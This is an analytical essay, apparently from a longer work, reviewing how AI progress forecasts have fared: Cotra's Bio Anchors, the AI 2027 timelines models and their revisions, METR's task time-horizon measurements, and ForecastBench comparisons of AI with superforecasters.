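By 2025 there were five years of new data on the extrapolated inputs. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but that it grew 10.7-fold. The 10.7 figure comes from Epoch AI's data and combines 3.6-fold growth in physical computation with 3.0-fold growth from better algorithms. Alexander therefore seems to have mistaken the measured growth in physical computation for the forecasters' assumption.

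His main source, John Crox's 2025 report card *Takeoff speeds update*, gives about 2.5-fold for Davidson's assumption and about 12-fold for the measured growth. The 2.5-fold figure also fits Cotra's date better. Twelve factors of ten would take about 22 years at 3.6-fold a year, ending in 2042, and less than 12 years at 10.7-fold a year, ending around 2032.

Better algorithms account for a little more than half of the gap. Cotra and Davidson assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, but the measured rate was about 200%. Alexander thinks they were nearly right about spending and the price of computation, but they left out that developers would also train models for longer. Davidson's settings imply that physical computation would grow about 1.9-fold a year, roughly half the measured rate.

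Cotra took her rate of algorithmic progress mainly from a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown. They retrained six image-recognition systems dating from 2012 to 2019 and found that the computation needed to match the 2012 system had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress because many researchers had worked directly on that narrow benchmark, whereas nobody could yet work directly on transformative AI. Later research found that algorithms improve up to ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching a 2012 image classifier was an easy task.

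Using the study's own rate, equivalent to a 1.7-fold improvement a year, would not have been enough to correct the forecast. In the rough calculation, it brings the date forward only to about 2044. If algorithms actually improve 3-fold a year, assuming 1.3-fold growth makes the estimate of their total gain more than 4,000 times too low after ten years.

The corrected rate may be wrong too, because researchers can't observe algorithmic gain directly and have to infer it by comparing models that reached the same performance with different amounts of computation. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates in which the computation needed for a given level of performance halves every six to eight months, or falls roughly 3-fold a year. But MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds that it fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year among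 models from 2023 to 2025. Extrapolating effective compute therefore involves much more judgement than extrapolating the price of solar panels.

### The finish line moved too

Alexander reports that Davidson's model gives 2030 when Crox reruns it with Epoch AI's numbers. Alexander doesn't mention that Crox also made the finish line 5,000 times lower. We can separate the effects of the two changes using Crox's results.

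| Yearly growth in effective compute | Finish line (operations) | Date of full automation |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (original) | 10³⁶ | around 2040 |
| About 12-fold (measured) | 10³⁶ | late 2034 |
| 2.5-fold (original) | 2 × 10³² | 2032 |
| About 12-fold (measured) | 2 × 10³² | late 2028 |

The headline date of 2030 is the average of three scenarios, in which full automation arrives in 2026, 2027–28 and 2035. The lower finish line brings the date forward by six to eight years and the faster growth by three to five, depending on which change is applied first. Crox himself attributes about half of the shift to the growth rates.

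To find the new finish line, Crox estimated that the best systems of 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, and that their training had used about 10²⁷ operations of effective compute. He then applied Davidson's estimate that going from 1% to 100% takes a million times more effective compute. This method judges remaining progress on a logarithmic scale. Crox considers that judgement more debatable than the change in growth rates. He says the 2.5% is hard to ground in data, and gave it a range of 1 to 10%.

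So the largest confirmed error in these models is in an extrapolated input, partly because only the inputs can be checked against data. The finish line could be wrong by more, but we won't know the true requirement until a system meets it. We can already discard some of the lowest estimates, since AI systems can do most tasks that take people a few seconds and this has not been enough for transformative AI. Alexander doubts that transformative AI requires planning over years, because people can split most long projects into shorter pieces.

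Such mistakes do shift the forecast date less when growth is faster. Setting the finish line ten times too low moves the date by one year at the measured rate, compared with two and a half years at the rate Davidson assumed.

Cotra's forecast has not strictly failed, since 2050 is still far off and AI has not yet produced economic growth of 20% a year. But if AGI arrives when most forecasters now expect, the probability of that outcome in her report will have been less than 10%. By 2022 she had shortened her own median to 2040, and she has since made short-range forecasts for 2026 that are much easier to score. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had warned that the model was overconfident because it used single fixed values for inputs such as the rate of algorithmic progress. He also correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed,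 though he had two more years of data.

### What the critics got right

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole method. He saw no reason to think that an AI's computing needs can be estimated from the computation in brains, let alone in nematodes. He also expected some new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant, just as no amount of engine power would have helped someone who didn't know how to build an aeroplane. He argued that if current methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones before then.

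Yudkowsky also invoked "Platt's Law", the observation that forecasts tend to put human-level AI thirty years away, as Cotra's did. Karnofsky answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that comparing Cotra's report with earlier forecasts did little to undermine it, and that he treated it as one tool for thinking about dates. Among those earlier forecasts, Moravec's first date was much too early, but Kurzweil and Legg used a far simpler calculation than Cotra's to reach the late 2020s, which now looks more plausible than her 2050.

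Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's date was probably too late, but it is harder to say whether he was right about the reason. Alexander argues that progress since 2020 has come mostly from more computation and steadily better algorithms, as Cotra assumed, and that no new paradigm has appeared. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that reasoning models, which improve their answers by computing for longer when someone uses them, are just the kind of change Yudkowsky meant. The essay estimates that GPT-5's training used at most about ten times as much computation as GPT-4's, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Progress continued, which a forecast based on training computation would not have predicted.

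A commenter on the essay countered that the extra thinking provided about two years of progress at low cost but soon becomes more expensive than hiring people, so it can't replace many further tenfold increases in training. I find this fairly persuasive as a defence of Cotra's framework, though two years is a large error for anyone who now expects AGI within three years.

The same essay objects to averaging the anchors. Averaging helps when several sound methods give slightly different answers, but it can't make guesses accurate if they have nothing to do with the quantity. Alexander defends the averaging by arguing that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one, a human brain planning over hours or days, barely changes the result. This shows that the evolution anchor did little harm, but not that the brain anchor is right.

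The blogger Nostalgebraist argued more narrowly that the report was an elaborate way of assuming Moore's law would continue, because if computation keeps getting cheaper for long enough, it will eventually reach any finish line. Alexander thinks this has turned out not to matter much, since AGI now seems likely to arrive before the price trend breaks down. Nostalgebraist also told readers, almost as an aside, to be wary of the algorithmic forecast, because Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on it than on any other part, and that forecast was the input with the largest error. His broader point, that a complicated model can depend on one or two weak numbers, has held up better than his argument about Moore's law.

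A reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested that if Cotra had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted some other input until the date looked reasonable again. When she shortened her forecast in 2022, she attributed the change largely to further thought and conversation rather than to events, and none of her roughly five changes simply raised the algorithmic rate. Alexander answered that she had used the only suitable study available and that her other inputs were more or less right. It's hard to see how anyone could settle this, but such adjustments are possible in any model with several inputs set by judgment.

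### AI 2027 and its list of gaps

AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI automating AI research during 2027. Its timelines model forecasts a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do the work of an AI company's best programmers faster and more cheaply. One version of the model extrapolates the length of the tasks AI can complete. The other, called "benchmarks and gaps", combines extrapolation with a list of what is missing:

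1. Take a benchmark of AI research engineering, METR's RE-Bench, and extrapolate when AI systems will reach the top of its scale.
2. List the ways in which real work is harder than the benchmark, such as larger codebases, longer projects and the lack of ready-made feedback.
3. Estimate how long AI will take to close each gap, and add these times to the date from the first step, allowing for AI speeding up the research.

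RE-Bench was a reasonable place to start because the best AI systems in late 2024 already scored about as well on it as human researchers when both had around four hours. The third step is difficult because nobody has a record of how quickly AI closes a gap such as learning to work without feedback. The forecaster has to guess, just as Khoja and Hiscott had to guess how long a breakthrough in memory would take.

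The model gave December 2028, but Eli Lifland, one of its authors, put his own median at 2030 to allow for mistakes in it. The team as a whole did not expect the scenario's dates either. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case, and notes that Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing. Alexander worked on the scenario himself, so his favourable view of Cotra's method is not an outsider's.

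In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a long critique of the timelines models. One objection was to the assumption that each doubling of task length might take less time than the one before. Under that assumption, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, as with the accelerating curves for information technology. The forecast date then depends mostly on the assumption, and hardly at all on what AI can do today or how long a task it must eventually complete.

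AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* acknowledges a few mistakes but rejects most of the criticisms and denies that the model was bad. The group later came closer to titotal on this point. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, listed two "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from task length. The first is that it is unclear what length would be enough, or whether any finite length would be. The second is that people disagree so strongly about whether doublings get faster that their predictions can differ vastly.

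### Five forecasts in twenty months

The group replaced its model in December 2025 and has revised its forecasts three times since. Like Cotra's model, the new one projects effective compute and estimates when there will be enough. It bases the finish line on AI's past performance instead of on biology, by extrapolating the length of tasks AI can complete to the level at which AI could take over coding. Its milestone is the "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

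| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 | Original model |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | New model, with less speed-up from AI along the way |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in task length, better coding agents |
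| August 2026 | Automated coder | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | Coding speed-up and revenue added as measures |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 | METR's estimate of how much AI is speeding up research |

The milestones differ, so the rows are not strictly comparable. An automated researcher is harder to build than an automated coder, so the last shift is larger than it looks.

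AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) supports its April revision by citing new models that kept to the faster trend in task length. It also mentions that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. Kokotajlo shortened his doubling time in the same revision. He also lowered his finish line, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His new date therefore reflected a changed judgement about the finish line as well as new measurements.

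The group has also checked the scenario's predictions against events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured quantities had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later data raised this to about 75%. Second Thoughts objected that the 65% came mostly from benchmark scores and data centres. Progress on uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up work, was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. An author replied that AI companies' revenue, which depends on real customers, had since overtaken the prediction.

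The August revision made uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, the preferred measure. The simplest version of the method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus one was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

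The present level is surprisingly uncertain for something that is already happening. An April survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4 times, which would bring the date forward to about September 2027. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound of 1.04 times, from a METR study, would push it back to spring 2030. Employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them, while METR thought its figure was too low because people who expected AI to be useful were less willing to take part.

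Forecasts from uplift, revenue and task length gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from three independent teams, because the same people chose the inputs for all three forecasts. AI Futures Project acknowledges that they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views.

Lifland also wrote in August that he was glad he had distrusted the original model, because 2030 now looked more accurate than December 2028, but that assessment lasted less than three months. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo's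 version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of that much speed-up by then.

All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. By this they mean that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They checked this date with several simple extrapolations, which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. They also kept only the runs of their own model that matched the 1.7 figure, and the median date in those runs was February 2027. I would put little weight on the February date. If the present situation was very unlikely under a model, the few runs that match it may do so for the wrong reasons, and the authors could not establish why their model had failed.

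The case for 2027 therefore rests largely on METR's estimate, which has a wide range and covers one company. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that forecasters should have shortened their timelines, but thinks they should have done so months earlier, since AI companies had already been describing how fast their internal work was going. He puts the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Both forecasts will be easy to check by the end of 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. If they do, the group's forecast, like the 1976 fusion plan, will have depended on a condition that nobody met.

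## Extrapolating the length of tasks that AI can complete

The time horizon is the closest equivalent in AI forecasting to Kasparov's chess rating. It measures AI systems and human work on one scale, so a forecaster can extend the trend to tasks that take a person a month or a year without guessing how much computation a brain needs. But AI Futures Project acknowledges that it is unclear what length would be enough.

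### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's measurements up to May 2026 used 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest takes a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. Each task comes with instructions and a program that marks the result pass or fail.

METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks and times them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable human times for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate.

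Each AI system then attempts every task several times, typically six to eight. METR fits a logistic regression, which describes how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

In this formula, t is the task's length, β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the system's 50% time horizon, since the formula gives 50% when t equals h. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. The system succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of length h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is a quarter of h if β is 1 and about a tenth of h if β is 0.6. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of a little over one hour.

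A two-hour horizon means that the AI succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a person two hours. The AI usually finishes them several times faster, and its chance of success varies from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours. On tasks of about that length, it always passed a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

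METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. In March 2025 this gave a doubling time of about seven months, possibly shortening to four months in 2024. In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228, which changed its estimates of the recent growth rates.

| Period | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, enlarged set |
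|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

"Every four months" can therefore refer to progress on the original tasks since 2024 or on the enlarged set since 2023. On the enlarged set, the doubling time since 2024 is closer to three months.

### Why the series stopped and restarted

In May 2026, METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that it could not reliably measure longer horizons. The Decoder reports a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks were at least 16 hours long, so there were few tasks that a strong model was likely to fail. METR published no further horizons for six months.

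In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) resumed the series that November with much longer tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months.

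These figures allow a rough test of the original trend. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about an hour, and Astra came out about 18 months later. Doubling every seven months would have given a horizon of about six hours by then, and doubling every four months about 23. If Astra's horizon is 40 hours, the seven-month trend predicts that level about 19 months too late and the four-month trend about three months too late. The comparison is imprecise because the new tasks differ from the old ones, but the seven-month trend was clearly too slow. A forecaster in March 2025 could have chosen either rate, and that choice changed the forecast far more than any detail of the fit.

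### How precise the measurements are

Horizon estimates for individual models are very uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Most of this uncertainty comes from having few tasks, so the estimate depends heavily on which ones are included.

Horizon estimates also depend on choices in the analysis. METR (2026) found that Opus 4.6's horizon drops from 12 hours to about seven if the calculation leaves out publicly available tasks, and to nine if it counts every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes as a pass. The second change shortens the horizon because occasional failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve slope more gently, which pushes its 50% point towards longer tasks. The human times are also noisy. METR estimates that a single person's time is usually within a factor of three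 of a task's true length, and that the noise may have inflated the leading models' horizons by a large amount.

The doubling time is much less sensitive to these errors. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take people and for people's failed attempts. These adjustments changed the horizons by up to a factor of 2.3, but never changed the doubling time by more than 10%. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 2.3 moves a forecast date by only about five months.

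An error that affects long tasks more than short ones changes the slope of the trend line. ErnestScribbler could not test whether more skilled people had attempted METR's harder tasks. If so, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and true growth would be faster than measured. Changing the set of tasks can also change the slope. When METR enlarged its set, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. These revisions shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131 without any new progress in AI.

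### The dispute over a levelling-off

METR rejects a logistic curve for the growth of the horizon because it sees no slowdown and because the curve's ceiling cannot be determined from early data. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) nevertheless fitted one to METR's estimates for 15 leading models, ending with OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They chose the curve that minimized squared error in the horizon itself. Its inflection point, where growth stops accelerating, fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

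They said they aimed to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are, and they called continued exponential improvement plausible. Still, their curve can be tested against later models. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. The best models measured around June 2025 had horizons of 94 minutes (OpenAI's o3, from April) and 109 minutes (xAI's Grok 4, from July), so the curve's ceiling must have been roughly three to four hours.

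Later models soon passed it:

| Model | When METR added it | Horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 21 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

Opus 4.5's result alone proved little, because its interval included the ceiling. METR measured the other two models on the enlarged task set, which gave GPT-5 a 55% longer time horizon than before. Raising the ceiling by 55% too would still put it at about six hours or less, below the lower end of Mythos Preview's interval.

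The method of fitting explains much of the result. Minimising squared error in minutes gives the longest horizons the most influence. A 10% error on GPT-5's original 138 minutes adds about 190 to the total, whereas an error of a factor of two on GPT-4's five minutes adds less than 30. The curve therefore follows the last few models, whose horizons had risen nearly in a straight line, and is barely affected by six years of earlier growth. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, which gives equal weight to equal percentage errors. Ge and colleagues report a much smaller squared error for their curve than for METR's, but acknowledge that the comparison is unfair because METR was minimising a different error.

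They also proposed a model in which a system's ability is the product of two parts: the basic language model and the reasoning training that OpenAI introduced with its o1 models in 2024. Each part follows a logistic curve, with inflection points in November 2024 and June 2026. Their product can look exponential until the last curve levels off, as with the stacked S-curves behind the long growth of computing. On this view, anyone who extrapolates METR's trend is implicitly assuming that new breakthroughs will keep arriving.

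This model's forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and then flattens. Continuing the seven-month doubling trend from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives a task length of only about six and a half hours for that month, so both forecasts were already too low when METR measured Mythos Preview. Astra's reported ability to complete tasks that take a working week also makes a plateau in mid-2026 look wrong. The general argument is harder to refute because its defenders can treat any new advance as one more curve. It would be testable only if they said beforehand what counts as a breakthrough.

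Jonas Moss reached a more cautious conclusion in a Bayesian reanalysis that Nguyen and Fithian cite. He fitted four growth models to METR's data and found that they matched the past about equally well but made different forecasts, so the data up to early 2026 gave no basis for choosing among them.

### Equal multiples are not equal steps

A straight line on METR's chart suggests that going from three minutes to 30 is as big an advance as going from 30 minutes to five hours, because both multiply the horizon by ten. Nguyen and Fithian tested this using the 228 tasks and the results of 26 AIs. METR's regression assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced that assumption with a flexible curve, the same for every AI, and estimated each task's difficulty from which AIs had solved it.

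Difficulty for AI rose fairly steadily with task length, except between about two and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Going from a three-minute task to a 30-minute one therefore added much less difficulty than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Their method also predicted success on tasks that were not used to fit it better than the standard approach did, on all 12 measures. The improvement came mostly from AIs with horizons of two to 15 minutes, which belong to GPT-4's generation.

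Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. They estimated each AI's ability directly, without converting it to human time, and after rescaling, these scores almost matched METR's published horizons. METR's horizons may therefore track general ability at software tasks, which has risen steadily, and express it in hours that are only approximately right.

No task in the set was longer than 30 hours, so a forecaster who extends the trend line to month-long tasks is extrapolating both the growth of ability and the relation between length and difficulty. AI will complete month-long tasks sooner than the line implies if they are hardly harder for it than week-long ones, and later if they demand something that short tasks don't test, such as learning on the job.

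### Tidy tasks and ordinary work

METR's tasks are tidier than most work because they are self-contained, can be scored by a program, and rarely involve other people or penalties for mistakes. METR timed people who were new to the material, so someone who already knows a project could be much faster. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin concludes from such differences and from METR's small sample of people that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

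Time horizons may grow at similar rates in different fields, even from different levels. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined other kinds of task, including self-driving and operating a computer, and METR reports similar exponential trends in other fields. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. In some fields the measure hardly works, because if longer tasks are not reliably harder for AI, there is no clear length at which it starts to fail. Nguyen and Fithian mention that human time was a poor guide to AI success in understanding videos, and in a separate study of a broad range of economic tasks.

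METR's November update included work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models can therefore complete software tasks that take people a working week and still fail at much shorter tasks of other kinds.

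The best evidence on real work comes from inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

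Putting these percentages into METR's formula, with the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale as the task length, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The horizon therefore doubled roughly every five months, which is close to the benchmark's rate. But the October horizon is about 18 times shorter than the working week reported for METR's tasks. METR's use of newcomers' times could explain much of this gap.

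The results are much less favourable at 80% reliability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates the horizon for real research tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for flawed tasks and tools, and nine minutes at Google. He argues that it is growing far more slowly than forecasts based on METR's chart imply. The same rough calculation from OpenAI's percentages supports his argument, giving about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October. These figures are unreliable, though, because the calculation extends the fitted curve to tasks much shorter than those in the two ranges. Still, AI may be getting better at long tasks faster than it is becoming reliable on short ones.

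### From a task length to a date

Suppose the 50% horizon on METR's tasks was 40 hours in November 2026. A month of work is 167 hours, which is log₂(167 ÷ 40), or 2.1, doublings away. A year of work is about 2,000 hours, which is 5.6 doublings away. If the horizon doubles every four months, it would reach a month of work in about 8 months and a year of work in about 23. If it doubles every seven months, it would take about 14 and 40 months. Counting from Astra's release instead would bring these dates forward by two or three months.

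The table shows the same calculation for other starting levels. The assumed horizon for METR's tasks at 80% reliability is 10 hours, a quarter of the horizon at 50% reliability. Mythos Preview has about the same ratio between its two horizons.

| Kind of task and reliability | Present horizon | One month, doubling every 4 months | One month, every 7 months | One year, every 4 months | One year, every 7 months |
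|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, 50% | 40 hours | July 2027 | February 2028 | October 2028 | March 2030 |
| METR's tasks, 80% | 10 hours | March 2028 | April 2029 | June 2029 | May 2031 |
| OpenAI's research work, 50% | 2.2 hours | December 2028 | July 2030 | March 2030 | August 2032 |
| OpenAI's research work, 80% | 16 minutes | December 2029 | April 2032 | March 2031 | May 2034 |

The dates range from July 2027 to May 2034, even though every row assumes that exponential growth continues. In the first row, both dates for a month-long task are earlier than METR's original forecast of late 2028 to early 2031. By the standard in the last row, AI would not be able to complete a month-long task until the end of 2029 at the earliest.

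Changing the target task length from a month to a year adds 3.6 doublings, which take 14 months at the faster rate and 25 at the slower one. Switching from METR's tasks to OpenAI's research work at 50% reliability adds 4.2 doublings, or 17 to 29 months. Using the slower rate instead of the faster one delays the earliest date in the table by only about six months, because few doublings remain, but delays the latest date by more than three years.

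A forecaster's choice of threshold can determine the forecast, even when the choice is reasonable. Kokotajlo's threshold is a year of work at 80% reliability. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, AI would reach that threshold on METR's tasks in June 2029. That is about a year later than his own April forecast, partly because his model lets doublings speed up. Someone who agrees with Alexander that people can split most long projects into shorter pieces might say that AI can already complete long enough tasks but still lacks reliability and judgement.

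The table also assumes that every kind of work shares the benchmark's doubling time. Rough estimates for March to October suggest that the 80% horizon for OpenAI's research work was growing at a pace that would double it about every 19 months. If that pace continued, the horizon would reach a month of work around 2041. Seven months of data are too few to establish a 19-month doubling time, but they also give little reason to assume a four-month one.

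## Forecasts of AI progress that can now be scored

The Forecasting Research Institute has estimated the date of one event in AI both by extending a trend and by asking people, which is about as close as AI forecasting comes to a direct comparison of the two methods. The event concerns how well AI systems forecast. The institute uses its benchmark, ForecastBench, to test AI systems on yes-or-no questions about the future and compare their Brier scores with those of superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments.

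### When AI would match the best human forecasters

Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, report a score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, where lower is better. The best models were improving by about 0.016 a year. Extrapolating that trend in October 2025, they projected that AI would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The institute's January update projected October 2026, with an interval from December 2025 to September 2027.

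The choice of curve mattered little because the gap to the superforecasters was small. GPT-4, from March 2023, scored 0.131. A straight line from that score through GPT-4.5's reaches the superforecasters' score around June 2026, while a curve that falls by a constant percentage each year reaches it in October 2026.

People's guesses varied much more. Bastani and colleagues wrote partly to settle a disagreement between the forecaster Nate Silver, who expected the wait to be 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen, who expected one or two. The institute also put a similar question to its regular panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*), as well as to superforecasters and members of the public. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median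 answers published in February 2026 were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. If that is right, the January extrapolation put parity three months too late, the median superforecaster at least a year and a half too late, and the median expert at least three and a half years too late.

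The two forecasts are not exactly comparable because they were about different events. The panel forecast when AI would beat the superforecasters' score, while the extrapolation estimated when AI would match it. The July announcement meant only that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. For the best of them, built by the company Cassi AI, the p-value was 0.41, so a gap at least as large as the one observed would occur about 41% of the time if the system and the superforecasters were equally good. This result does not show that AI has beaten the superforecasters, so the event the panel forecast may not have happened yet.

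Some panellists gave early dates but didn't think the milestone meant much. One pointed out that with new AI systems tested every two weeks, one of them would eventually pass by chance. Another superforecaster in effect judged how much progress remained, writing that "the last bit of improvement is going to be brutally hard". That improvement doesn't seem to have taken long, though it may have been difficult.

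Bastani and colleagues also extrapolated the benchmark's two halves separately. One half consists of questions that a program generates from data series, such as whether an inflation measure will rise. They projected that AI would match the superforecasters on these in June 2026, and it did in May. The other half comes from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The projected date for those questions was March 2026, and a system first ranked above the superforecasters in July. But the trend on market questions was hard to interpret, because several models had copied the market prices they were shown. GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

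### How firm the parity is

The superforecasters answered questions for the benchmark only in mid-2024, so the AI systems of 2026 faced different ones. To compare them, the institute adjusts each score for question difficulty. Even GPT-4.5 shared no questions with the superforecasters, so the institute compared them through other models that shared questions with both. The institute acknowledges that this method becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

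Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, has a commercial interest in the answer, but several of its objections are sound. Its paper *Not So Fast* argues that superforecasters do best when they work in teams and update their forecasts, and that those in the 2024 round worked largely alone and updated little. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, but only one still did in April, after more questions had resolved. Another problem is that systems can copy market prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that no forecasters on ForecastBench, including the superforecasters, reliably beat the prices they were given, so a system that copied those prices well would look about as good as the best people.

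In a more recent comparison, the forecasting site Metaculus has its professional forecasters and a team of the best AI systems answer the same questions each season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the AI team's average score relative to the professionals, where zero means they did equally well.

| Season | AI team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
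| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The latest gap is far too small to be statistically significant, which supports the claim of near parity with a human baseline that isn't two years old. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

The same table also shows a risk of extrapolation. A straight line through the first four seasons falls by 3.5 points a quarter, so in mid-2025 the trend was for AI to fall further and further behind, but four noisy results were too few to extrapolate. By February 2026 Metaculus had other data, and Metaculus (2026) projected that AI models would pass its professionals by mid-2027. In July, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* used Metaculus data to estimate that parity was about six months away. These extrapolations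 of roughly the same event ranged from late 2026 to mid-2027, a much narrower spread than the panel's.

Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI system won Metaculus's seasonal public tournament in September 2026, and that other AI systems came second and fifth. These results cover conventional questions that resolve fairly soon. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* notes that in a test about a year earlier, AI did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a market crash.

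### The 2022 tournament

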